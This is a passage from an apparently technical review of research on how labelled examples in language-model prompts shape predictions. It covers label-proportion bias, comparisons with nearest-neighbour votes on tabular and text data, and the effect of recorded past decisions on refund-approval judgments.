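Falcon-40B's result on RTE is much stronger evidence that a model can avoid relying on the label proportion. Half of the correct answers in RTE are "yes", so a model that always gives the same answer gets an F1 of only 0.33. With an instruction, Falcon-40B averaged 0.74 and stayed within 10% of its best score at all 11 proportions, including the two at which every example had the same label.

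A drop in F1 on BoolQ is also easier to justify than a drop on RTE. If a model doesn't know the answer to a general-knowledge question, the question gives it almost no evidence either way, so it is reasonable to guess from the share of "yes" among the examples. The experiment doesn't separate the questions a model could answer from those it couldn't, so it can't show how much of the drop came from sensible guessing.

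### Eight examples and 197 tasks

In 2024, *Beyond Performance* tested Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) on a much broader set of 197 tasks, each with two labels. Every prompt had eight examples, with the labels split anywhere from 4–4 to 8–0. At each level of imbalance, one set of examples had more of the task's first label and another had more of the second. On average, performance and bias changed little until seven or eight of the examples had the same label. Models further trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to the imbalance than the base versions.

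A Bayesian would also show some of this pattern, with the last two positives having a much larger effect than the two before them. Under the same starting assumption as before, going from four positives out of eight to six raises the prior odds from 1 to about 2.3, and going from six to eight raises them to 9.

The averages may also hide changes in the predictions. One of the paper's two bias measures is the distance between a model's average probabilities and an even split, whichever label the model favours. Suppose a model gives "yes" an average probability of 70% after a balanced prompt, 85% after a prompt with mostly "yes" examples, and 55% after one with mostly "no" examples. The bias is 20 points after the balanced prompt, and 35 and 5 points after the other two, which also average 20. The average bias would stay the same even though the model's predictions followed the label proportion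 closely. The second measure, which compares accuracy on the two labels, also ignores which label the model favours.

The result is therefore good evidence that moderate imbalance rarely makes these models more biased overall, but weaker evidence that the proportion doesn't affect their predictions. The choice of examples had a much clearer effect. When the researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 five different sets of eight examples per task, its average F1 was 0.36 with the worst set for each task and 0.57 with the best.

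### Newer text models

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and direct replications on newer text models seem to be rare. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) is a partial replication in which a language model acts as a judge, grading another model's answers. The judge, a small 2024 model called Llama-3.1-8B, decided whether answers to questions about video clips matched the reference answers. It received only text, and its prompt included four graded answers as examples. The researchers changed how many of the four were marked "Yes" but kept the same 200 answers to be graded. Two people also graded those 200 answers, and another language model settled their disagreements. By this standard, 56.5% of the answers in the first dataset were acceptable.

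| Examples marked "Yes" | Judge's acceptance rate | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 of 4 (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 of 4 (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

The second dataset shows the same jump. With three "Yes" examples, the judge accepted 83.0% of the answers, against a human standard of 63.5%.

With the jump, the judge became far more lenient, but it still distinguished acceptable answers from unacceptable ones about as well as before. The error counts for the first dataset imply that it accepted 73% of the acceptable answers and 38% of the unacceptable ones after one "Yes" example, and 94% and 76% after three. The odds of acceptance were about 4.5 times as high for acceptable answers as for unacceptable ones after one "Yes" example, and about 4.8 times as high after three. This fits an overweighted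 prior better than it fits a shortcut in which the content no longer matters.

It is harder to explain why the acceptance rate didn't fall after three "No" examples, since a Bayesian's prior would shift equally in both directions. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans toward acceptance, so a prompt with mostly "No" examples must first cancel that lean. But with balanced examples on this dataset, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the human standard.

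The experiment also had only one set of examples for each lopsided proportion, and the set with three "Yes" labels had a different mix of question types. The other four-example sets gave acceptance rates within about four points of one another on the full test, so ordinary variation is unlikely to have caused a jump this large, but the question mix is harder to rule out. In prompts with a single example, a "Yes" label raised acceptance by 5 to 7 points over a "No" label. This suggests that the labels themselves have an effect, but the comparison is weak because it used only two examples per label.

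Predictions can also be lopsided when the label proportion is exactly 50%. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) reports that models with 8 or 9 billion parameters often gave almost every query the same label. After eight film reviews with alternating labels, Llama-3 answered "positive" 91% of the time and Qwen3.5 88%, although half of the test reviews were negative. When "strong" and "weak" replaced "positive" and "negative" for the same pool of reviews, Llama-3 answered "strong" 59% of the time and Qwen3.5 48%. With "quiet" and "loud", Llama-3 answered "quiet" every time.

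The label counts can't have caused these nearly constant answers, because the examples were balanced throughout. In an experiment with only unbalanced prompts, a preference for one label word could easily look like majority-label bias. Guo and Yuan also checked whether the features still affected the model's probabilities. When they subtracted each condition's average log-odds, accuracy recovered in 36 of the 45 conditions with nearly constant answers, but in the other nine there was no sign that the model had used the query. The failures are surprisingly severe for film reviews, which even the much older GPT2-XL could rank well, so the result needs replication.

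### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

*BiasICL* (2025) ran the experiment on medical images with three commercial models released in 2024 and since replaced: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the first task, the models judged whether a photographed skin lesion was malignant. The examples came from a pool of 311 images, and the test set contained another 104, about 25% of them malignant. In the second task, the models looked for a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. The examples came from a pool of 400 patients, and the test set contained 100, half of whom had a pneumothorax.

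The researchers kept the number of examples constant, though the paper's text doesn't give the number, and raised the share of positives. They repeated each test three times with different examples in different orders. The share of positive predictions rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples. In the text, the researchers note two exceptions but don't explain them. Both occurred on chest X-rays when every example showed a pneumothorax. Those prompts have no healthy lung to compare with the query, so they differ from the others in more than their label proportion.

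Claude 3.5 Sonnet is missing from the chest X-ray results because it declined to answer too often to produce reliable figures. Leaving it out was reasonable, since the X-rays it did give answers for might have been unusually easy, but the chest X-ray results therefore come from only two models.

The straight line may be evidence against pure reliance on label proportions. The models gave yes-or-no answers, and the researchers set them to choose the most probable answer rather than draw one at random. If a model gave every image the majority label, its positive predictions would jump from 0 to 100% once positives passed half of the examples. A gradual rise suggests that the answers for some images changed from "no" to "yes" at a lower share of positives than others, as they would if the images' features mattered.

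There is another possible explanation. To save money, the researchers put several test images in each prompt, so a model could have matched the label proportion across the group without comparing any test image with the examples. After a prompt with 30% positives, for example, it could have answered "yes" to three images out of ten. Testing one image at a time would rule this out. The experiment also reports only an average over all the images, which shows that the predictions depend on the label proportion but not whether the images also affected them. Reporting the rate of "yes" answers separately for malignant and benign lesions at each proportion would help answer that.

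### Different proportions for different groups

A second experiment in *BiasICL* kept the total number of examples the same but made positive labels more common in one demographic group than in the other. The groups were patients with light and dark skin for skin lesions, and men and women for chest X-rays. In most of the tests, the models predicted more positives for the group with more positive examples. The largest gap between groups was 30 percentage points for skin lesions and about 10 for chest X-rays. These gaps were errors, because the true rates of positives in the test images were the same for both groups.

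A model that used only the overall label proportion would have treated the two groups alike. These models seem to have identified the patient's group and applied the label proportion among that group's examples. This resembles the pneumonia classifier described by Geirhos and colleagues, which identified the hospital and used its pneumonia rate. A group's rate can be a sound prior if the examples are a random sample, but it should have little influence when the lesion itself provides strong evidence. The experiment doesn't measure how strong that evidence was for the models.

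The researchers suspect that the gap was larger for skin lesions because skin tone is easier to recognise than sex in chest X-rays. The models identified skin type very accurately without any examples, but identified sex much less reliably, even with up to 50. If this is right, models that get better at recognising groups will also become more susceptible to the bias. The two tasks differ in many other ways, though, and the researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

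Examples with equal label proportions across groups didn't always produce equal predictions. Without examples, GPT-4o predicted malignancy about equally often for light and dark skin. After examples in which both groups had the same malignancy rate, it predicted malignancy about 10 percentage points more often for dark skin. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a gap of around 20 points without examples, and balanced examples reduced it only modestly. On chest X-rays, neither model developed a clear gap between men and women.

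As the number of examples grew, GPT-4o's F1 on skin lesions unexpectedly rose for patients with dark skin and fell for patients with light skin, whichever group the examples came from. The researchers had matched the prompt's malignancy rate to the test set's, so a mismatch in label proportions can't have caused this. A gap between groups is therefore weak evidence of a label-proportion effect unless it changes when the proportions do.

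### Sixteen examples with the same label

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of fairness in predictions from tables, used the most recent commercial models in these experiments. The tasks were to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, whether a defendant will reoffend, and whether a customer will default on a credit payment. The researchers didn't report the effect of the label proportion separately, but two of their prompts allow an approximate comparison. Both had 16 examples, all from the disadvantaged group. In one, half had the favourable label, such as a high income, and in the other all of them did.

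On the income task with groups defined by sex, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.7% when every example was labeled high-income. Its recall, averaged over the two labels, stayed at about 73%. A model that gives everyone the same label would average 50%, so GPT-4o-mini was still using people's features when its examples had only one label.

About a quarter of the people in this dataset earn more than $50,000. Given that rate, the reported figures imply that GPT-4o-mini predicted a high income for about 30% of people after the balanced prompt and about 25% after the prompt with only high earners. Majority-label bias would have raised that share. The four newer models in the study (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking) didn't collapse either. With groups defined by race, they were 0.2 to 2 points more accurate on the income task when every example had a high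 income.

The credit task gave a different result. With groups defined by sex, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 62.8% to 71.3% when none of the example customers had defaulted, but its average recall fell from 61.0% to 57.6%. Most customers in the data don't default, so these changes mean the model predicted "no default" more often, as expected from majority-label bias. With groups defined by age, almost nothing changed.

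These differences may not come from the labels at all, because the researchers replaced examples instead of relabelling them. On the income task, for instance, the ages, occupations and working hours in the prompt changed along with the labels.

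## Comparing the model with a vote of the same examples

The labels of the examples most similar to a query are often enough to give a good prediction. When a language model is given such examples, much of its accuracy may therefore come from the search that found them. Comparing the model with a vote of the same examples shows how much the model adds.

### Nineteen datasets and eight shared neighbours

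Wang and colleagues made this comparison on 19 public datasets, on subjects such as machine failures, software defects, customer churn and student dropout. Thirteen of the datasets have two labels, and the other six have three to seven. Four open-weight models (Gemma3-12B, Gemma3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) predicted each test row's label from its eight nearest training rows.

The competing prediction came from a vote that gives closer neighbours more weight:

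$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]}{d(x, x_i)}$$

Here $d(x, x_i)$ is the distance between the query $x$ and its $i$-th neighbour, $y_i$ is that neighbour's label, and $\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$ is 1 if the neighbour has label $c$ and 0 otherwise. Each label's score is the sum of 1/distance over the neighbours with that label, and the prediction is the label with the highest score. If any neighbours are practically identical to the query, only those neighbours count, with equal weight.

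Weighting votes by inverse distance can overturn a narrow majority. Suppose a pump has five neighbours that failed, each at distance 2, and three that survived, each at distance 1. The failures score 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 and the survivors score 3, so the weighted vote predicts survival. Overturning a 7–1 split is much harder, because the single neighbour would have to be less than one-seventh as far away as the others.

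When the search could choose from all the training rows, the vote averaged 85.50% accuracy and the best model, Gemma3-27B, averaged 85.26%.

| Model | Accuracy minus the vote's (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | −0.24 | −1.12 to 0.53 |
| Gemma3-12B | −1.93 | −3.31 to −0.79 |
| Qwen3-32B | −1.95 | −3.30 to −0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | −3.53 | −5.42 to −1.84 |

The vote was significantly more accurate than three of the models and about as accurate as Gemma3-27B. Gemma3-27B's small deficit comes from one diabetes dataset, where it was 6 points less accurate than the vote on test sets of only 77 rows. Over the other 18 datasets, it was on average about 0.1 points more accurate than the vote.

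The quality of the search mattered far more than the choice between a model and a vote. With only 16 candidate rows to search, the vote's accuracy was 72.81% and Gemma3-27B's was 72.73%, both almost 13 points lower than with the full training set. Wang and colleagues also tried searching by comparing text embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent each row written out as text. This lowered accuracy by about 16 points for both the vote and Gemma3-12B, and by 24 points for Qwen3-8B.

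The vote's lead was also fairly stable. Using 4 or 16 examples instead of 8 rarely changed which predictor was best. Writing the rows as sentences and adding rules derived from the training data helped Qwen3-8B by up to 3.5 points, but the vote still had the highest average accuracy.

### Where the neighbours disagree

The overall averages combine gains over the vote on some queries with losses on others, and whether the models gain or lose depends largely on label consensus. At a consensus of 4/8, three models beat the vote, by up to 3.60 points (Gemma3-27B), while Qwen3-8B did worse than the vote. From 5/8 to 7/8, the vote beat every model, by up to 9.91 points (over Qwen3-8B at 5/8). At 8/8, the differences almost disappeared.

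In two-label datasets, a consensus of 4/8 is a tie, so the models' gains at that level must come from something other than the label counts. The source may be the order of the examples rather than their features. In datasets with more than two labels, a consensus of 4/8 can also be a 4–2–2 split, in which one label has the most votes.

How the models compared with the vote also varied with the neighbours' distance from the query. Wang and colleagues sorted the queries in each dataset into five bands by their average distance to the eight neighbours. Among queries where no label had more than four of the eight neighbours, Gemma3-27B beat the vote by 8.1 points in the closest band. All four models beat the vote in the middle band, but did worse than the vote by 1.6 to 9.8 points in the farthest band.

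The result for the farthest band is surprising because distant neighbours are weaker evidence about the query, so a model that can use the meaning of the features should have more to add there. One possible explanation is that the vote used the exact distances, which the models never saw, but the experiment doesn't test this. With a consensus of 5/8 to 7/8, distance hardly mattered. The vote did better in 58 of the 60 combinations of model, consensus and distance band.

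### When the model overrides the vote

An override is a case where the model and the vote disagree and exactly one of them is right. The following rates are averages of those that Wang and colleagues report for each dataset.

| Model | Helpful overrides (model right, vote wrong) | Harmful overrides (model wrong, vote right) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 3.2% of queries | 3.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | 3.7% | 5.6% |
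| Qwen3-32B | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6% | 7.2% |

The models were about equally good at correcting wrong votes. They differed mainly in how often they replaced a correct vote with a wrong answer, and Gemma3-27B performed best because it did this least. Corrections outnumbered these errors only at a consensus of 4/8, and only for the three models that beat the vote there.

These models don't simply count labels. On the diabetes dataset, which has two labels, Qwen3-8B disagreed with the weighted vote on 36% of the test rows and Gemma3-12B on 33%. A model that counted labels without weighting them would also disagree with that vote after some ties and 5–3 splits, but these are unlikely to account for a third of the rows. Harmful overrides also outnumbered helpful ones when seven of the eight examples shared a label. In those cases, a model that departs from the majority usually has to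 choose a label that only one example has, or that none has.

A model can disagree with the vote without comparing features well. On a dataset of phishing websites, Qwen3-8B made harmful overrides on 11.2% of the queries and helpful ones on only 1.0%, while the other three models made harmful overrides on less than 1%. A constant preference for one label could produce a result like Qwen3-8B's.

Memorisation is another possible cause, because the datasets are public. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested for it with Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from early 2026. They removed all examples of one class from the prompt and asked for the labels of rows from that class. A predictor that learned only from the prompt would never predict the missing class. Claude predicted it almost every time for the famous iris and breast cancer datasets,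 and often for two others. None of these four is among the 19 datasets in the vote comparison, but a model may have memorised parts of those as well.

Garnelo and Czarnecki also compared Claude's predictions with those of standard classifiers, using whole tables in the prompt instead of retrieved neighbours. On artificial tasks with two features, Claude's predictions matched a rule that copies the nearest example's label on 91.0% of the points. On real tables with more features, none of 252 classifiers matched Claude on more than 64.8% of the predictions. To test whether Claude was falling back on the most common label as the number of features grew, they replaced a growing share of each classifier's predictions with that label. Even the share that best matched Claude raised agreement by at most 0.64 points. A preference for the majority label therefore doesn't explain Claude's errors on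 wide tables, although Claude was often no more accurate on them than always guessing that label.

### What accuracy leaves out

Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, which can be high even when a predictor misses every case of a rare class. In their machine-failure dataset, about 3.4% of the cases are failures, so a predictor that never predicts failure would be 96.6% accurate. The vote's accuracy was exactly 96.60% with 16, 32 and 64 candidate rows, so it probably predicted no failures. With the full training set, its accuracy was 97.58%, which could mean it found anywhere from 29% to 100% of the failures, depending on the number of false alarms.

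How good the overrides look also depends on the choice of measure. Four datasets with fairly rare positives, three on software defects and one on purchases by online shoppers, account for roughly half of the total deficit of each of the three weaker models. Most neighbours in such datasets carry the common label, so an override usually predicts the rare one. On the software-defect dataset KC1, Qwen3-8B made helpful overrides on 6.2% of cases and harmful ones on 17.7%. If most of these overrides predicted a defect, the model found many defects that the vote missed but raised almost three false alarms for each. A software team might accept that ratio, but it would need precision and recall to judge it.

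The experiment also gave the models little opportunity to compare cases carefully. They had to answer with a single number, and the researchers turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The researchers instructed the models to infer the label from the retrieved examples, which may have discouraged them from using other knowledge. All four models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model that reasons before answering might add more to the vote, especially when the neighbours' labels are split.

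### Neighbours with balanced labels

Wang and colleagues tested two of the models on neighbours with balanced labels, which people sometimes propose as a remedy for prompts with uneven label proportions. From the 32 nearest rows, they repeatedly took the closest remaining row with whichever label had the fewest examples so far, until they had eight. Both models did worse on all 19 datasets than they did with the nearest eight rows. Gemma3-12B's accuracy fell from 84.19% to 76.70%, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 82.59% to 72.01%.

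Some loss was inevitable, because balancing discards the information in the neighbours' label proportion. It also brings in less similar examples, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the label counts.

The results on PC3, one of the software-defect datasets, do suggest that the label counts mattered. Gemma3-12B's accuracy there fell from 86.4% with the nearest eight rows to 65.6%, so it got about 34% of the cases wrong. About 10% of the cases are defects, so missed defects can account for at most 10 of those 34 points, and at least 24% of all the cases were false alarms. The same calculation for the nearest eight rows gives a minimum of only about 3%. A model that relied on a label proportion near 50% would raise many false alarms, though the more distant examples may also have contributed.

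### A vote on political texts

The contribution of the examples' labels can easily look larger or smaller than it is, as a comparison on text shows. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied models that annotate political texts for social scientists. A researcher normally gives the model a codebook, which defines each category, and may add labelled examples. The categories were 49 policy positions in sentences from party manifestos, 12 kinds of political violence in reports from Pakistan, and several kinds of protest in US news articles. For each text, a search found the most similar labelled texts, with 8 for manifestos, 20 for violence and 10 for protests.

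The vote chose the most frequent label among the same texts and used total similarity only to break ties. The test-set scores below are weighted F1, an average of each category's F1 that gives common categories more weight.

| Predictor | Manifestos | Violence | Protests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, codebook only | 0.404 | 0.548 | 0.658 |
| Mistral-7B, codebook and examples | 0.551 | 0.774 | 0.677 |
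| Llama-3.3-70B, codebook only | 0.485 | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, codebook and examples | 0.570 | 0.806 | 0.639 |
| Vote of the same examples | 0.515 | 0.760 | 0.649 |

Adding examples raised Mistral-7B's score on manifestos by 0.147 over its score with only the codebook. The vote alone scored 0.111 above that same baseline, recovering about 75% of the gain. On violence it recovered 93%. The figures on a separate development set were 74% and 88%, so the paper's headline range of 74–93% covers both sets. Mishra and colleagues leave out protests because the gain there was too small for a stable percentage.

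The headline range applies only to Mistral-7B. The same calculation for Llama-3.3-70B gives about 35–55%, largely because it did better than Mistral-7B with the codebook alone, while the vote's score was the same for both. The percentage therefore depends heavily on how well a model does without examples. It also doesn't show that Mistral-7B was voting. Testing that would require comparing the model's answers with the vote's case by case.

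The full prompt, with codebook and examples, beat the vote in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, by 0.015 to 0.056. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B on protests, where the full prompt scored 0.010 lower, which could easily be chance. But the full prompt wasn't always a model's best prompt. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.610 on manifestos with examples and no codebook, 0.095 above the vote, so the model was clearly contributing something beyond the labels there.

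The models improved most on the vote when the neighbours disagreed. On manifesto sentences whose two leading labels had the most similar support, Mistral-7B was right 47.6% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 49.2%, compared with 28.9% for the vote. When all eight neighbours had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 89.2% for Llama-3.3-70B and 83.1% for Mistral-7B. Mishra and colleagues didn't test these subgroup differences for significance, but the differences closely resemble those on tables.

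### Swapping labels and missing rare categories

In the annotation study, Mishra and colleagues also tested directly whether the examples' labels influence predictions. For each dataset, they picked two categories, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", and swapped their labels in the examples without changing the texts. They then looked at test texts that the model had originally placed in either category. When the prompt had examples but no codebook, Mistral-7B switched to the other label for 45–70% of these texts and Llama-3.3-70B for 69–89%.

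Adding the correct codebook reduced the switching by very different amounts. Llama-3.3-70B then switched on 9% of the manifesto sentences but 79% of the violence reports. So the examples' labels do influence the predictions and sometimes outweigh written definitions.

Swapping two labels can't show whether a model counts labels or matches texts, because it changes both the counts and the label of the most similar example. There is a hint in one manifesto sentence, which said that everyone should benefit as the economy improves. Among its eight examples, "equality" and "civic-mindedness" appeared twice each and every other label once. Mistral-7B chose "economic growth", the label of the most similar example, when the right answer was "market regulation", so its mistake did not come from following the most frequent label.

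Retrieved examples can still hurt performance when a category is rare. Only 12% of the news articles in the "demonstration" category had any neighbour with the correct label. A vote can't choose a label that none of the neighbours have, and a model that relies on the neighbours is unlikely to. On the protest data, adding examples to the codebook lowered Llama-3.3-70B's macro-F1, which weights every category equally, from 0.480 to 0.411. Mistral-7B's macro-F1 fell from 0.437 to 0.430 even though its weighted F1 rose. On the other two datasets, where the search found the right labels more evenly, both measures improved.

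Retrieving the same number of examples from each category gave worse results on the violence reports. Mistral-7B's weighted F1 was 0.719 with two examples from each of the 12 categories, and 0.782 with the 24 nearest examples regardless of category.

### How often models agree with the vote

In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared each model prediction with an unweighted vote of the same examples. They used six text datasets and three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat), and separated queries whose examples all had the same label from those with mixed labels. The following results are for GPT-4o-mini with ten examples.

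| Task | Queries with unanimous examples | Agreement when unanimous | Agreement when mixed | Vote's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 labels) | 49% | 99% | 82% | 88% | 89% |
| News categories (10 labels) | 34% | 100% | 76% | 82% | 87% |
| Human or machine-written text | 5% | 85% | 55% | 59% | 58% |
| Implicitly offensive prompts | 16% | 99% | 92% | 78% | 78% |
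| Film reviews | 26% | 87% | 66% | 72% | 92% |
| Sentiment of tweets (4 labels) | 5% | 69% | 48% | 46% | 70% |

On news topics, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the vote on about 90% of all queries, but in almost half of them the examples all had the same label. When the examples had mixed labels, it agreed on 82% of queries, which is still high for a task with four labels.

On film reviews, the model was often right to disagree with the vote. A search based on the general meaning of a text can find reviews of similar films that express different opinions, and the vote was right only 72% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4o-mini. Even when all ten examples had the same label, the model disagreed with the vote on about 13% of the reviews, so it was clearly not following the label proportion alone.

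On human and machine-written text, GPT-4o-mini and the vote were almost equally accurate but made very different predictions. With mixed examples, they agreed on just 55% of the texts. They would have agreed on about half by guessing at random between the two labels.

High agreement can be misleading too. GPT-4o-mini and the vote agreed on about 93% of the offensive-prompt queries, but both gave the label "offensive" most of the time. Narnoli and Surdeanu correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was only 0.33 on this task, which implies that chance would produce about 89% agreement. The same problem would arise in predicting fraud or equipment failure, where two predictors can agree on nearly every case because both rarely predict the event.

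On five of the six tasks, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the vote on mixed examples more often than GPT-4o-mini did. On offensive prompts, Qwen-7B-Chat agreed with unanimous examples only 36% of the time. Its accuracy was 50%, compared with 78% for the vote, so it often gave a different answer when the examples' label was correct.

Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that models behave like a vote when the examples are relevant to the query and rely on what they learned in training when they aren't. They had a person judge the relevance of the examples for 50 queries per dataset. For GPT-4o-mini with 20 examples, the correlation between a dataset's average relevance and its kappa was 0.80. This is suggestive, but with only six datasets it just misses the usual threshold for significance. They also acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish cause.

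A further check compared each model's answers after ten poor examples, which had little relevance to the query, with its answers after none. For GPT-4o-mini, agreement (kappa) was 0.98 on news categories, so the poor examples changed almost none of its answers. On the sentiment of tweets, kappa was 0.13, so they changed many. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat had kappas below 0.1 on human and machine-written text. The explanation therefore holds for some tasks and models but not for others.

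### Why agreement doesn't prove a shortcut

A model can agree with a vote simply because both are right. *TestNUC*, a 2025 study of text classification, found that a text's nearest neighbours often had the same true label as the text, and that a majority vote of those labels was consistently accurate. A model that compared features carefully would also be right in most of these cases, so it would agree with the vote without counting labels.

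The accuracies of the vote and the model set a minimum for how often the two agree. On news topics, the vote was right for 88% of the queries and GPT-4o-mini for 89%, so both must have been right, and so agreed, on at least 77%. If their errors were unrelated, they would have agreed on about 79%. They agreed on about 90%, so they shared more errors than chance would produce.

Shared errors are better evidence of a shortcut than shared successes, but they can also have other causes. In the comparison on tables, the four models gave the right answer in only about 22–26% of the cases that the vote got wrong. A model that copied the majority label would repeat most of the vote's errors, but so would a perfect Bayesian if those errors were unpredictable, as they are for the pumps at 4.5 mm/s when vibration is the only evidence. An article that is mislabelled or unusual for its topic can also mislead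 both a careful reader and a vote.

A vote should differ most clearly from a good comparison when the prompt contains evidence that the vote doesn't use. *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this case. The task is to predict a grammatical feature of a language from related languages, languages spoken nearby and other known features of that language. Llama-3.1-70B had a macro-F1 of 0.909, compared with 0.770 for a vote of the related languages and 0.759 for a vote of the nearby languages. On a harder subset, the model scored 0.893 and the two votes scored 0.538 and 0.459, respectively.

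The gap is much larger than any on the tables, and following the majority label of one group of neighbours can't account for it. The gap doesn't show exactly what the model did instead, because each vote used only one of the three kinds of evidence and the model had all three. Combining them is not easy, since a random forest (a standard classifier that combines many decision trees) trained on the same three kinds scored only 0.731. But Llama-3.1-70B may have learned facts about many of these languages in training, and could have answered some of the questions without using the neighbours.

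## Approval decisions with retrieved past cases

When the rules don't settle a refund request, an organisation's decisions on similar requests can be a good reason to decide it the same way. Following the labels in the prompt may then be correct, unlike with film reviews, where the labels of other reviews don't affect whether a review is positive or negative. Yao and colleagues tested how far models follow the labels.

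### The decision task

The model receives an organisation's written rules, a request and three past cases, and has to approve or deny the request with a one-sentence reason. Its instructions are to apply the written rules to the facts of the request, so the past cases are only guidance.

The main experiment uses 65 requests judged under paraphrases of nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules, Apple's warranty and eBay's money-back guarantee. All 65 are close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which approved each one to three times in four tries without past cases. A second set has 34 requests to six fictional shops and insurers, whose rules no model could have seen in training.

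For each of the 65 requests, one person wrote six past cases by changing one to five details of the request. Under the rules, the facts support approval in three of these cases and denial in the other three. The prompt shows one of these sets of three, with every case marked as approved, every case marked as denied, or no decisions. In two of these six combinations, the recorded decisions contradict the facts. DeepSeek decided each request six times under each combination.

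### One refund request with two records

The refund request mentioned earlier came from a Steam customer whose game lost its online co-op mode in an update. The prompts in the two columns below differ only in the decisions recorded for the past cases.

| Part of the prompt | Past cases marked as denied | Past cases marked as approved |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Six paraphrased Steam rules | Same |
| Request | Bought 9 days ago, played for 3 hours, no refunds in the past year | Same |
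| Past case 1 | Unspent in-game currency for another company's game | Same |
| Past case 2 | Same game, but the account has a ban for cheating in it | Same |
| Past case 3 | Same game, bought 200 days ago and played for 120 hours | Same |
| Decision on each past case | Deny | Approve |
| **Result:** approvals in six tries | 0 | 6 |

The rules guarantee a refund for requests made within 14 days of purchase and with under 2 hours of play. Other requests, including this one, go to a discretionary review and may be approved or denied. Each past case has a weakness that this request lacks. The rules exclude the in-game currency in case 1 and the banned account in case 2, so checking the "approved" record against them would reveal at least two mistakes.

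DeepSeek approved the request in one of six tries without past cases, and in none when the prompt included the same three cases without their decisions. The "approved" labels therefore caused the increase in approvals, while the "denied" labels could hardly lower approval because it was already near zero.

### Recorded decisions and facts push in opposite directions

Across all 65 requests, DeepSeek's approval rates were as follows. Without past cases, it approved 55.1% of the time.

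| Decisions on the past cases | Facts support approval | Facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| All approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| All denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing three denials to three approvals raised approval by 41.7 points on average. Compared with past cases without decisions, denials lowered approval by about 29 points and approvals raised it by about 13.

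The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the cases carried no decisions, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 percentage points lower if the facts supported approval than if they supported denial. Most of this difference came from the cases that supported approval, which lowered the rate by 22 points compared with a database search that returned nothing. The cases that supported denial had no detectable effect.

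Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may use clearly approvable cases to infer what the request lacks, such as a playing time under 2 hours, or strong past cases may raise its standard for approval. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) found a similar pattern when GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Llama 2 model rated how relevant documents were to a search. The models gave documents lower scores after a batch of more relevant ones.

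Three people judged 40 of the requests from the written rules alone and reached a clear decision on 39. Approvable past cases lowered DeepSeek's approval by about 25 points on the requests that people would approve and by about 23 on those they would deny, so the effect of the facts isn't just a correction toward the right answer. The two groups had only 19 and 20 requests, so a moderate difference in the effect could have gone unnoticed.

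The table also rules out the simplest form of label following, in which DeepSeek's decisions depend only on the label proportion. If they did, the two cells in each row would be equal, but they differ by 23 to 30 points.

Approval rates in the four cells with recorded decisions fall in the order that a concern for consistency would produce. The rate is highest, at 73.6%, when the organisation approved a weaker request, which gives it a strong reason to approve this one. It is lowest, at 5.6%, when the organisation denied a stronger request, which gives it a strong reason to deny this one. Approving a stronger request or denying a weaker one gives less guidance, and the rates in those cells fall in between. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek reasons this way, since the same order would result if approval labels raised the rate and stronger past requests separately lowered it. Consistency also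 can't explain the row without decisions, because there are no past decisions to be consistent with.

### Differences between models

Yao and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The table gives changes in approval in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Change in the past cases | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials become approvals, fictional policies | +53.7 (40.7 to 66.7) | +31.2 (18.4 to 44.6) | +30.9 (16.9 to 45.7) |
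| Denials become approvals, public policies | +41.7 (31.3 to 52.0) | +32.7 (22.2 to 41.9) | not tested |
| Facts support approval instead of denial, public policies | −26.2 (−40.0 to −12.8) | −21.0 (−35.4 to −9.5) | not tested |

The researchers chose requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, so its larger label effects don't show that it is more suggestible. Many of these requests were not close for Luna. Without past cases, it gave the same answer in all six tries on 45 of the 65 public-policy requests. The recorded decisions still changed its approval rate by 27 points on those requests, and by 45 points on the other 20.

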